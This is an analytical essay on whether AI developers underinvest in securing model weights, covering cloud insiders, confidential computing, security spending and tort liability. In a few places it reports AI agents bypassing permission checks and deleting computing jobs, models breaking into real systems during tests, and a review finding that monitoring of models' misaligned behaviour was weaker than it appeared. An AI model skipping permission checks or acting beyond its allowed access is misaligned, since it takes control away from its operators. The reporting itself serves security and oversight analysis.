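*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a fuller account of what is probably the same incident, since the month, the contractors and the two-week period all match. According to the report, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that nobody had accessed weights or customer data, and that it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

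The outsiders could therefore use the model but did not have a copy of it, and Anthropic could shut them out. These assurances come from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in giving them, though the press accounts don't contradict them. The quick containment is less impressive given that outsiders could use the model for roughly two weeks.

Another disclosure in the same report shows how a gap can persist when several companies share a task. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that let about 50,000 vendor staff use Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, from May 2025 to April 2026. Only the vendors had vetted these workers. Anthropic controlled the filters, and the setting that switched them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic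 later reviewed saved conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

### Whether a provider's staff are insiders

A developer could offset some of these weak incentives by holding its suppliers to its own standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to document how its models meet the ASL-3 standard even in a partner's environment. The standard covers attacks by "corporate espionage teams". The exception that AI Lab Watch criticised is for "sophisticated" insiders and does not specify whom they work for. Anthropic's changelog shows that the policy previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

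Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy because, if a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered a theft, the company's own specialists could reach the machines, alter the access records and extract the weights from memory. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year, and compared the resulting scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

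Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied to Habryka that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope, because people at a provider who had access to the weights counted as insiders. Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees and perhaps its contractors. He estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and said he would push for clearer wording.

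The two answers are compatible, since Anthropic can apply the same protections everywhere and leave the same kinds of attacker out of scope everywhere. Karnofsky's reasoning was sensible for the models of the time, because his main worry was small groups of terrorists, who are unlikely to be able to recruit a data-centre executive. But a foreign intelligence service could recruit or plant a technician at a provider, and the 2025 standard included no commitment to stop that.

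Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. But Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It plans instead to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to fund "moonshot" research on defences against the best-resourced attackers. Cloud providers would have to take part in any move to the higher levels. Thiergart said that SL5 would require developers, large cloud companies and the government to build a solution together.

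The August risk report lists ten protections for model weights, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how much data can leave the network. Most govern accounts, software and network traffic, which a developer can control as a cloud customer. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten, so outsiders cannot tell whether the protections are weaker at some providers than at others.

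OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft goes beyond hosting. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, and they listed model weights among the things Microsoft has rights to. A standard that treated Microsoft only as a hosting provider would not account for Microsoft's own legitimate reasons to handle the weights.

### The case for large clouds and confidential computing

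A start-up that left the cloud might well be less secure. Amazon or Google can spread the cost of guards, custom hardware and specialist teams over millions of customers, while a start-up would have to pay for all of this itself and compete for the same scarce experts. The large providers also have long experience with state attackers. Google redesigned much of its security after Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009.

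This is a good argument for renting the lower layers, but it does not show that providers spend enough on securing them. A provider can protect the weights better than a start-up would and still spend much less than the potential loss to outsiders would justify. A provider's size also creates a risk, since one breach can expose many customers, as in the Storm-0558 intrusion, where a single key gave access to many organisations at once.

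Confidential computing lets a developer rely less on the cloud provider to protect its model weights. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage, but a server must decrypt it before use. With confidential computing, the chip encrypts the data in memory, using a key that never leaves the hardware, so the provider's administrators and base software can read only encrypted data. Before releasing the decryption key for the weights, the developer requests an "attestation" from the chip, which is a signed statement of exactly which software is running. If anyone has altered the software, the statement will not match the one the developer expects, and the developer will withhold the key to the weights.

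This addresses Holmström's problem directly, because the developer can check part of the provider's work instead of trusting it. It works much less well against someone who can touch the machine, such as a provider's technician or a spy working as one. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing under $1,000 sits between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and to forge attestations, including for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design the technology to withstand physical attacks. The technology also does not help when the approved software has a flaw or the thief is one of the developer's own engineers.

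Adoption has been slow. Habryka noted in late 2025 that most of the measures in Anthropic's own paper on the subject were not yet standard practice in data centres. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither was among the six priorities judged most cost-effective. The provider would have to install much of the equipment, while most of the benefit would go to the developer and the public. A developer could still pay for it through a higher price, and a contract that specifies particular hardware is easier to enforce than a general requirement to be careful.

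## How far current security falls short of state-level needs

The fifth step of the market-failure case is that security is weaker than the models warrant, and the sixth is that weak incentives are part of the reason. These claims need different evidence, because a developer can be poorly protected against foreign states without spending too little. Better protection may not exist yet, or may cost more than it is worth to anyone.

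### Protection, spending and incentives

The protection gap is the difference between the security level a developer has and the level its models require. A developer at SL3 whose models require SL4 has a gap of one level. The spending gap is the difference between what a developer spends on security and what would be best for society. In the earlier example, the developer spends $0.35 billion a year when $1.31 billion would be best, so its spending gap is $0.96 billion a year.

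Incentives may cause only part of a spending gap. If the managers in the example also overlooked three out of four thefts, they would spend $0.12 billion, and the gap would grow to $1.19 billion. Their mistake would cause $0.23 billion of that gap, and their indifference to other people's losses would cause the remaining $0.96 billion.

Even if the developer raised its security spending to the level that is best for society, it might not be protected well enough. It would still face a 1.4% yearly risk of theft, and a strict reviewer might place it below SL5.

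### The reported SL3 ratings

The reported ratings of SL3 or just below for OpenAI and Anthropic come from two unnamed people cited by the Financial Times on December 4, 2026. Faisal notes that Reuters could not verify the report and that Anthropic disputed its description of the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems.

A security rating is less reliable when the reviewer lacks access to the company's systems. An outside reviewer can read the company's policies and interview people who have worked there, but cannot check whether a forgotten server still holds a copy of the weights. Undisclosed defences could make the rating too low, and undisclosed weaknesses could make it too high. A single rating for a whole company is also crude, because a developer may guard an unreleased model much more closely than one it runs in dozens of data centres.

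Other evidence is consistent with the ratings. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic's own documents are stronger evidence, because the company can see its defences and has no commercial reason to understate them. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it aimed the security measures at non-state attackers and predicted that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

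According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its protections to guard against criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders were out of scope, as were states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers, though it was investing heavily in becoming able to.

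Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders, which may explain why the reported ratings are close to SL3. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates. A company that only just met Anthropic's standard would therefore stop most of the attackers that SL3 covers, but not some insiders. A reviewer could reasonably rate that company at SL3 or just below it.

Anthropic also gave two reasons why the gap may widen. Its models are improving faster than its defences, so attackers have more reason to use their best methods. As developers block distillation and check their customers' identities more strictly, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

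### METR's review of the risk report

In October, METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might themselves act harmfully, but did not rate the company's defences against spies. Anthropic lists weight security in that part of its report as one of the controls on what its own models can do inside the company.

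The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

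That finding bears indirectly on weight security. Anthropic's public list of ten protections for its weights omits caveats to six of them. Those caveats may not be trivial, since outsiders who read unpublished material about a different set of controls thought less of those controls afterward. Anthropic still has good reason to withhold the caveats, because a list of weaknesses would help a thief.

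### What other developers disclose

The other large American developers publish policies that describe the security they aim for, but few of these policies show how well a company protects its weights now.

| Company and policy | Security it describes | Position on state attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Protection against criminals, activists and corporate spies | Out of scope for now; recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for some models |
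| Google DeepMind, 2025 | RAND levels matched to dangerous abilities, starting at SL2 | Recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Its own standard for models with "High" abilities | No RAND level; would halt development of a "Critical" model until it had set a standard |
| Meta, 2025 | Restricted access and protection against hacking for the riskiest models | Protection only as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
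| xAI, 2025 | Enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" | Makes no claim to stop states |

None of the five companies claims to have state-level protection today. Meta's condition of commercial practicability is the most relevant to the market-failure case, because a measure can be commercially impracticable for Meta and still be worth its price to society. The policies are also hard to compare, because Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to set targets while OpenAI lists its own controls, and a reader cannot tell how the two correspond without inspecting both companies.

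### The level the models call for

The size of the gap depends on which security level one thinks the models need. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company wants this standard to cover insiders up to and including the chief executive. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, called for at least SL5 once AI makes AI research more than five times as productive.

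A company at SL3 would be one level short of Anthropic's recommendation and two short of the commenter's. Either recommendation is easier to defend for models and research results that companies keep private than for today's released models. A critic could argue that the released models need neither level, since a thief would gain only a few months' use of them. But in the week of the Financial Times report, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking and government secrets. A foreign intelligence service would want those discoveries and any model that could produce more of them.

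Anthropic accepts the fifth step in substance. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, puts security against theft first among the areas where the company must improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically".

### Spending and staff

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between how dangerous AI companies say their models are and how much they spend to protect them. She told the Financial Times that the companies could do far more and that the government should require them to. Neither Faisal nor Mehta, who also reported her remarks, gives a figure for what the companies spend.

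Anthropic wrote in May 2024 that about 8% of its employees worked in security or closely related areas, and that it expected the share to grow. Later that year it estimated that meeting the ASL-3 standard would take roughly 5–10% of employees. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published a security budget, so outsiders can at best look at companies that have.

| Organisation | Yearly security spending | Share of revenue | Share of staff |
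|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | No figure | No figure | About 8% |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2019 | Nearly $600 million | About 0.5% | About 1% |
| Bank of America, 2021 | More than $1 billion | About 1.1% | No figure |
| Microsoft, 2021 pledge | About $4 billion | About 2.4% | No figure |

The banks' figures come from their chief executives, and Microsoft's comes from a promise to spend $20 billion over five years. Microsoft is the closest to Anthropic in value. It was worth more than $2 trillion when it made the promise, and Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing. But Microsoft's total includes work on the security products it sells. Defence companies would be a better comparison because foreign states want their designs, but these companies rarely publish security budgets and can often recover part of the cost through their government contracts.

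A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would spend about $250 million on security at JPMorgan's rate and $1.2 billion at Microsoft's. The range is too wide to tell whether any particular budget is adequate. Banks may also underinvest. They have to defend hundreds of thousands of employee accounts and millions of customer accounts, whereas a developer's most valuable secrets are a small number of very large files.

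Anthropic has 8% of its staff working on security, compared with JPMorgan's 1%, but the difference is mostly because AI companies have few employees for their value. JPMorgan had more than 3,000 people working on security when it was worth about $350 billion. To match that ratio of security staff to market value, Anthropic would need about 13,000. Nobody would recommend hiring by that formula, but it shows that Anthropic's security staffing can look generous relative to its headcount and far too small relative to its value.

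Measuring an AI developer's security spending gap requires knowing both its budget and how much risk further spending would remove. Nobody has published a credible estimate of that risk reduction for any frontier developer.

### What state-level protection would cost

Published estimates of what SL4 and SL5 would require mostly cover time and difficulty, and few give a dollar figure. AI Lab Watch and AI Frontiers both warn that SL5 could be prohibitively expensive, and Thiergart expects that companies and the government will have to build it together. A board could not tell from these sources whether it would have to spend $500 million or $50 billion.

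Classified computing gives a rough idea of how far AI systems can be isolated. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a contract worth about $600 million over up to ten years to build a private cloud for the US intelligence agencies. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had spent 18 months building a service that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 for those agencies on a network cut off from the internet. A company can therefore run a finished frontier model in isolation. Training new models that way is harder, because researchers constantly bring in new code and data and take out results.

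Amazon's later plans allow a comparison at the scale of today's AI industry. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $50 billion in about 1.3 gigawatts of AI computing for US government customers, including those who handle top-secret material. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion for roughly 30 gigawatts, or about $47 billion per gigawatt.

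The two sums cover different things, and some of Amazon's government computing is not classified, so the lower figure does not show that secure computing is cheaper. But secrecy is unlikely to multiply the cost of a data centre several times, since most of the money goes on chips, buildings and power that any data centre needs.

Suppose state-level protection added 25% to the cost of one gigawatt of capacity, enough for a very large training site. At OpenAI's average cost per gigawatt, that would be about $12 billion, or less than 1% of the company's computing commitments. Spread over eight years, it is about $1.5 billion a year, or 3% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion. The 25% is invented, and a classified data centre might still fall short of SL5, given how often spies have penetrated government agencies. Even so, a leading developer could afford a sum of this size, though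 it is large enough that a board might refuse on commercial grounds.

Slower development could cost more than construction. Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access could all slow model development. If late releases cost a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion 5% of that revenue, it would lose $2.5 billion, well above the yearly building cost in the example.

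### Whether weights can be protected at all

Brundage coined the half-joking term "security doomer" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. He disagrees, at least about model weights. Like RAND, he stresses that the weights file is huge and few people need it, so a developer can let requests and answers through a few closely watched channels without letting the weights out.

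A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Suppose, to illustrate his argument, that a data centre sends out 100 gigabytes of answers a day through strictly limited channels, and that a thief could hide stolen data in a tenth of that traffic without raising an alarm. Removing the whole file would take 200 days, by which time the developer might have a better model. The thief could shrink the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and finish in 50 days. Limits on outgoing data therefore give other defences more time to catch the thief, but they don't stop a technician from walking out with a drive.

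Anthropic already uses limits of this kind, but Brundage's full plan goes much further. Several people would have to approve any transfer of weights, devices at both ends of each cable would pass only permitted kinds of data, guards would watch anyone near the chips, and well-funded teams would test the defenses by repeatedly trying to break in.

He points to secrets that people do manage to keep, such as the private keys held by companies that vouch for the identity of websites. These keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and the companies routinely protect them. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because such a key is tiny and can stay inside a sealed device that performs one simple operation, while a popular model's weights must be in use on thousands of chips at once.

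Brundage conceded in 2025 that an important tool was missing. The confidential computing features then on sale could not handle the weights of full-sized commercial models, and nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. His optimism is therefore about what developers could achieve with research and government support, which is compatible with the view that no developer could buy SL5 today.

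### Explanations other than weak incentives

The most important rival explanation for the protection gap is that some of the necessary security tools do not exist yet. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic's recent security goals include "moonshot R&D", which suggests that the company cannot buy everything it needs. But missing tools cannot explain a developer's failure to use the ones that exist. Weak incentives may also contribute to the shortage, because chip makers have little reason to develop protections that their customers will not pay for.

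Developers also compete for a small number of people who know how to defend against intelligence services. Frontier developers have offered individual AI researchers pay worth tens of millions of dollars, so any one developer could outbid a bank or a government agency for security specialists. If all of them did so at once, they would take specialists from one another and from other important targets. OpenAI has moved production engineers to security work, which suggests another way around the shortage, since much of the work requires good engineering more than experience in intelligence.

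Rosen argues that companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialist expertise. Without them, a developer may guard against outdated methods or underestimate the likelihood of a serious attack. Hiring people who once had access helps a little. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024, but a former official cannot pass on current secrets. Developers can read RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights without a clearance, so a lack of classified information doesn't justify leaving a well-known route open.

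Each of these explanations has a different effect in the worked example's table. A shortage of specialists halves the protection each dollar buys. Without the missing tools, no amount of spending can remove five percentage points of the original 20% risk. Poor intelligence leads managers to believe the risk is a quarter of its actual size.

| Case | Developer's yearly spending | Risk that remains | Best yearly spending for society | Risk that remains |
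|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.35bn | 4.5% | $1.31bn | 1.4% |
| Too few specialists | $0.43bn | 6.3% | $1.80bn | 2.0% |
| Missing tools | $0.29bn | 8.9% | $1.12bn | 6.2% |
| Poor intelligence | $0.12bn | 8.9% | $1.31bn | 1.4% |

The developer underinvests in every row, so showing that tools are missing or specialists are scarce does not refute the sixth step. But how much incentives matter varies widely. When tools are missing, a developer that took full account of everyone's losses would lower the risk only from 8.9% to 6.2%. When intelligence is poor, an accurate briefing would halve the risk without changing the developer's incentives, and taking full account of outsiders' losses would then lower it to 1.4%.

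A developer with missing tools and a developer with poor intelligence also face the same 8.9% risk. An inspector who measured only how easy the weights were to steal would give both the same rating, although one needs better technology and the other needs better information. So the SL3 ratings, even if accurate, cannot settle the sixth step.

### Measures that developers could have taken

A list of the security measures that developers could have bought but didn't, with their prices, would help settle whether they underinvest. In the worked example, a measure that cut the yearly risk of theft by one percentage point would be worth $100 million a year to the developer and $1 billion a year to society.

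| Yearly price of the measure | Likely reason for not buying it |
|---|---|
| $20 million | A mistake, since the measure would pay for itself |
| $400 million | Weak incentives |
| $2 billion | Good sense, since the measure costs more than it is worth to anyone |
| Not for sale | A technical limit |

The evidence that critics of AI companies cite most readily is the companies' failure to take cheap security measures. This failure shows that technical limits only partly explain why security falls short, but it is usually a sign of carelessness or poor information rather than weak incentives.

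In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a "failure of operational security" and flaws in its models' behaviour for incidents in which the models broke into real computer systems during tests. In three of the incidents, an outside company's misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident, on a computer cluster that held very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task. Old instructions led the agent to start others that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but it still doesn't monitor all use of such clusters.

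Neither case involved the theft of weights, but an intruder or a disloyal employee could exploit the same gaps in logging and permissions. Updating old instructions and checking a network setting take very little time or money, so these look like mistakes Anthropic would have wanted to avoid out of self-interest.

Evidence about measures in the middle price range is scarcer and more useful. One test is whether security improves when a developer has more to lose but the technology stays the same. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sped up a security clampdown after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, which OpenAI said had copied its own through distillation. OpenAI had introduced fingerprint checks, kept key technology on computers that were not connected to the internet, and blocked outside connections unless someone approved them. All of these methods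 were many years old, but OpenAI now faced the threat of a private loss to a competitor.

This fits the sixth step well, but OpenAI's models were also becoming more valuable and more dangerous, so stricter security may have been worthwhile in 2025 and not in 2023. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's decision to move engineers in August 2026 and to Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run. A late improvement is a sign of underinvestment only if the measure would have been worthwhile earlier.

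Internal records could resolve much of this, because they include security teams' requests for money, staff and permission to slow other work, along with managers' reasons for their decisions. If managers refused requests mainly because a release could not wait or because the company itself had little to lose, incentives would be the main cause. Many approved posts that the company could not fill would point to a shortage of specialists, and an approved budget with nothing suitable to buy would point to missing tools. The closest public evidence is the emails in which OpenAI's executives put test deadlines ahead of better monitoring, but these concern the containment of models. An inspector with legal access to such records at several developers could ask the same questions about the protection of weights.

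## Liability and insurance as ways to make developers bear the cost

A developer that had to pay for all the harm caused by a theft would count other people's losses among its own costs. In the worked example, its stake would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion, and it would choose to spend $1.31 billion a year on security, the amount that is best for society. Tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from those who wrongfully harmed them, is economically attractive because it could create this incentive without an official having to tell the developer which measures to buy.

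The incentive depends on victims winning compensation after every theft. If they win after only one theft in ten, the developer expects to pay outsiders an average of $9 billion per theft instead of $90 billion, so it spends $0.52 billion on security. A court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by ten, but the developer would then owe $900 billion, which very few companies could pay.

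### Shavell's conditions

Economists usually judge liability by four considerations from Shavell's (1984) *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what liability and regulation each cost to run. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do. It also takes less effort to administer, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

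Neither of liability's advantages over regulation is large here. A developer knows its own systems best, but intelligence agencies know more about the attackers. There are also so few frontier developers that supervising all of them would cost little compared with the possible harm.

A more serious problem is that developers may be unable to pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He thought a bill of that size could bankrupt the smaller AI developers, though not Alphabet or Microsoft. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and could probably raise $20 billion by selling shares. But a disaster could cost far more than $20 billion, and news of it would lower the share price.

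Liability's biggest weakness is that the developer is likely to escape a lawsuit. A theft may go undiscovered, its victims may be unable to trace their losses to the stolen model, and some losses, such as a weaker military position, give no private plaintiff a claim. Suppose a quarter of thefts are discovered, victims can trace the harm in half of those cases, and private claims cover $36 billion of the $90 billion in external losses. The developer then expects to pay $4.5 billion per theft (0.25 × 0.5 × $36 billion).

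| Case | Developer's stake in a theft | Yearly security spending | Yearly risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $10bn | $0.35bn | 4.5% |
| Undiscovered, untraced and unclaimable losses | $14.5bn | $0.44bn | 3.7% |
| Victims win after one theft in ten | $19bn | $0.52bn | 3.2% |
| Developer can pay at most $40bn in damages | $50bn | $0.90bn | 2.0% |
| Full liability | $100bn | $1.31bn | 1.4% |

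With these invented figures, a developer with limited assets still does most of what society would want, while one that expects to escape most lawsuits hardly changes its behaviour. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) concludes that liability and regulation usually work best together, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers can escape paying.

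### Duty and breach after a theft

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and two years later uses the model to shut down hospital networks, killing patients. American courts generally have no jurisdiction over a foreign government's hacking from abroad, so the victims would sue the developer.

Victims could not rely on product liability, the law on defective goods, because it applies only to things a company sells or distributes. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that negligence does cover badly guarded weights. Victims would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

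The closest precedent on duty of care comes from a lawsuit over the 2001 anthrax letters. The widow of Robert Stevens, who died after inhaling anthrax at his Florida workplace, sued the US government and a private laboratory, alleging that poor security had let someone take the bacteria. The defendants argued that they owed no duty of care to a stranger killed by an unknown criminal. Justice Anstead (2008) rejected that argument for the Florida Supreme Court in *United States of America, et al. v. Maureen Stevens, etc.* He wrote that a laboratory that chooses to work with such a substance must take reasonable care to prevent its theft and misuse.

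A plaintiff could make much the same argument about a model that helps to design weapons. But the court stressed that the public could hardly protect itself once anthrax was loose. A hospital can at least repair its software. Courts in other states need not follow Florida's. The court decided only the question of duty and left open whether the laboratories had caused the death. The federal government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting fault.

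A court deciding whether the developer breached its duty might use a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. This test is close to the one economists use for underinvestment. If a $400 million measure would cut the yearly risk of theft by one percentage point and so spare outsiders $900 million in expected losses, leaving it out would be negligent.

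The developer could not avoid liability just by showing that its competitors' security was no better. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios, although few tugs carried them. Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt new devices. The developer would have a better defence if nobody could have stopped the attack. If SL5 protection was not yet available at any price, lacking it would not be careless, and the victims would bear the loss.

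Evidence of a breach of duty would come largely from the developer's own records, such as security staff's warnings and executives' replies. This gives a company a reason not to investigate its weaknesses too closely. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying in AI because society depends on developers to discover the dangers.

### Causation and recoverable losses

The foreign state's crime would not automatically excuse the developer. Under a widely cited summary of American tort law, a third party's crime does not break the chain of causation if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The rule fits careless protection of model weights well, because the purpose of guarding them is to stop theft and misuse.

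It would be harder for victims to prove that the attack would probably not have happened without the stolen model. The developer could argue that the attacker could have used its own models, models it had distilled, or free ones released since the theft. The best evidence might be classified. Ramakrishnan notes that judges often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. That would help the victims, but they would still need to know that a theft took place.

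Even plaintiffs who proved all this could recover only some losses. Patients' families could claim for deaths, and a hospital could claim for equipment that the attack physically destroyed. A supplier that lost a month's sales because the hospital was closed probably could not claim, because negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Courts tend to refuse governments' claims for the ordinary cost of public services, such as the emergency response, and nobody could sue for a lost lead in military technology.

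Liability is therefore most useful against thefts that lead to visible physical harm. Criminals are more likely than spies to cause that kind of harm soon after a theft, and developers already have the strongest incentive to stop criminals.

Legislatures could fill some of these gaps but have mostly held back. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed liability on some AI companies. The state's 2025 law, S.B. 53, focuses on reporting and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it does not focus on liability for harm. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

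### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for extending it to frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he writes that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people.

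Under strict liability, people harmed by a theft of model weights would not have to prove that the developer's security was unreasonable. The developer would also have to pay for thefts that no reasonable precaution could have stopped, which would give it a reason to look for new precautions or keep fewer copies of the weights. But victims would still have to discover the theft and trace their losses to it.

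Strict liability can work worse than negligence when a developer might go bankrupt. Ramakrishnan makes this point with different examples. Suppose the developer in the worked example could pay at most $25 billion in damages. Under strict liability, it would spend $0.74 billion a year and leave a 2.4% risk, because it would ignore any harm beyond what it could pay. Under a negligence rule that required $1.31 billion of spending, it would avoid all liability by complying. Complying would cost it about $1.46 billion a year, including its own expected loss, compared with $1.57 billion if it fell short, so it would comply. The advantage disappears if lawsuits are unlikely, because a developer that expected to pay only $4.5 billion per theft would find it cheaper to be negligent.

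Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, while much of the good goes to other people. A developer might respond by making a useful medical chatbot refuse to answer questions. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits separately, which Ramakrishnan considers impractical. The objection is much weaker for stolen weights, because a thief can remove a model's restrictions, so a developer cannot reduce its liability for theft by making its public chatbot refuse more questions.

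Another objection, which Geistfeld raises in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is that strict liability would duplicate the health and other insurance that many victims already have, and customers would pay for both. Any gain in safety would have to be worth that extra cost.

Neither rule can make a company pay for a disaster that exceeds its assets. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for that risk before a disaster happens. When a developer causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, through conduct that could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophic risk.

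Suppose criminals steal a model and do $50 million of damage with it, and 20 such thefts happen for every theft that leads to a $500 billion catastrophe. Adding $25 billion in punitive damages to each of the 20 smaller awards would charge developers for the whole catastrophe before it happened. But each addition would be 500 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

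Weil accepts two limits on the scheme that are important for weight theft. In an online comment, he says it would work poorly if near misses were rare, and a foreign service that steals a model quietly may leave no near miss. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also acknowledges that developers might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large ones. He would therefore base the punitive damages mainly on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. For weights, that reduction may be very little, because a developer could stop most criminals with SL3 protection and remain almost as exposed to states as before.

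### How an insurer could improve security

Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, with larger requirements for more dangerous models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance would guarantee that some money was available for victims. It could also make developers pay for the risk every year through premiums, rather than only if they lost a lawsuit much later.

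Suppose the developer faces full liability and buys $20 billion of cover from an insurer that can measure its security accurately. A fair premium, before expenses, would be the risk multiplied by the cover. That is about $890 million a year at a 4.5% risk and $280 million at a 1.4% risk. If the developer counted only its premium and its own loss, it would spend $670 million a year on security and leave a 2.6% risk. If the insurer charged the same premium regardless of security, the developer would go back to spending $350 million, a loss of care that economists call moral hazard.

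Insurers can limit moral hazard by inspecting clients, refusing to cover careless ones and making the rest pay the first part of any loss. The US government once hoped that these practices would improve computer security in general. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the cyber insurance market, expecting insurers to discover which defences worked and reward companies for adopting them.

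Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that this mostly did not happen. Insurers sent out long questionnaires but seldom checked how well clients had carried out the measures they listed. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but forget that some old accounts lacked it. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Some avoided collecting detailed reports on breaches because plaintiffs might obtain them.

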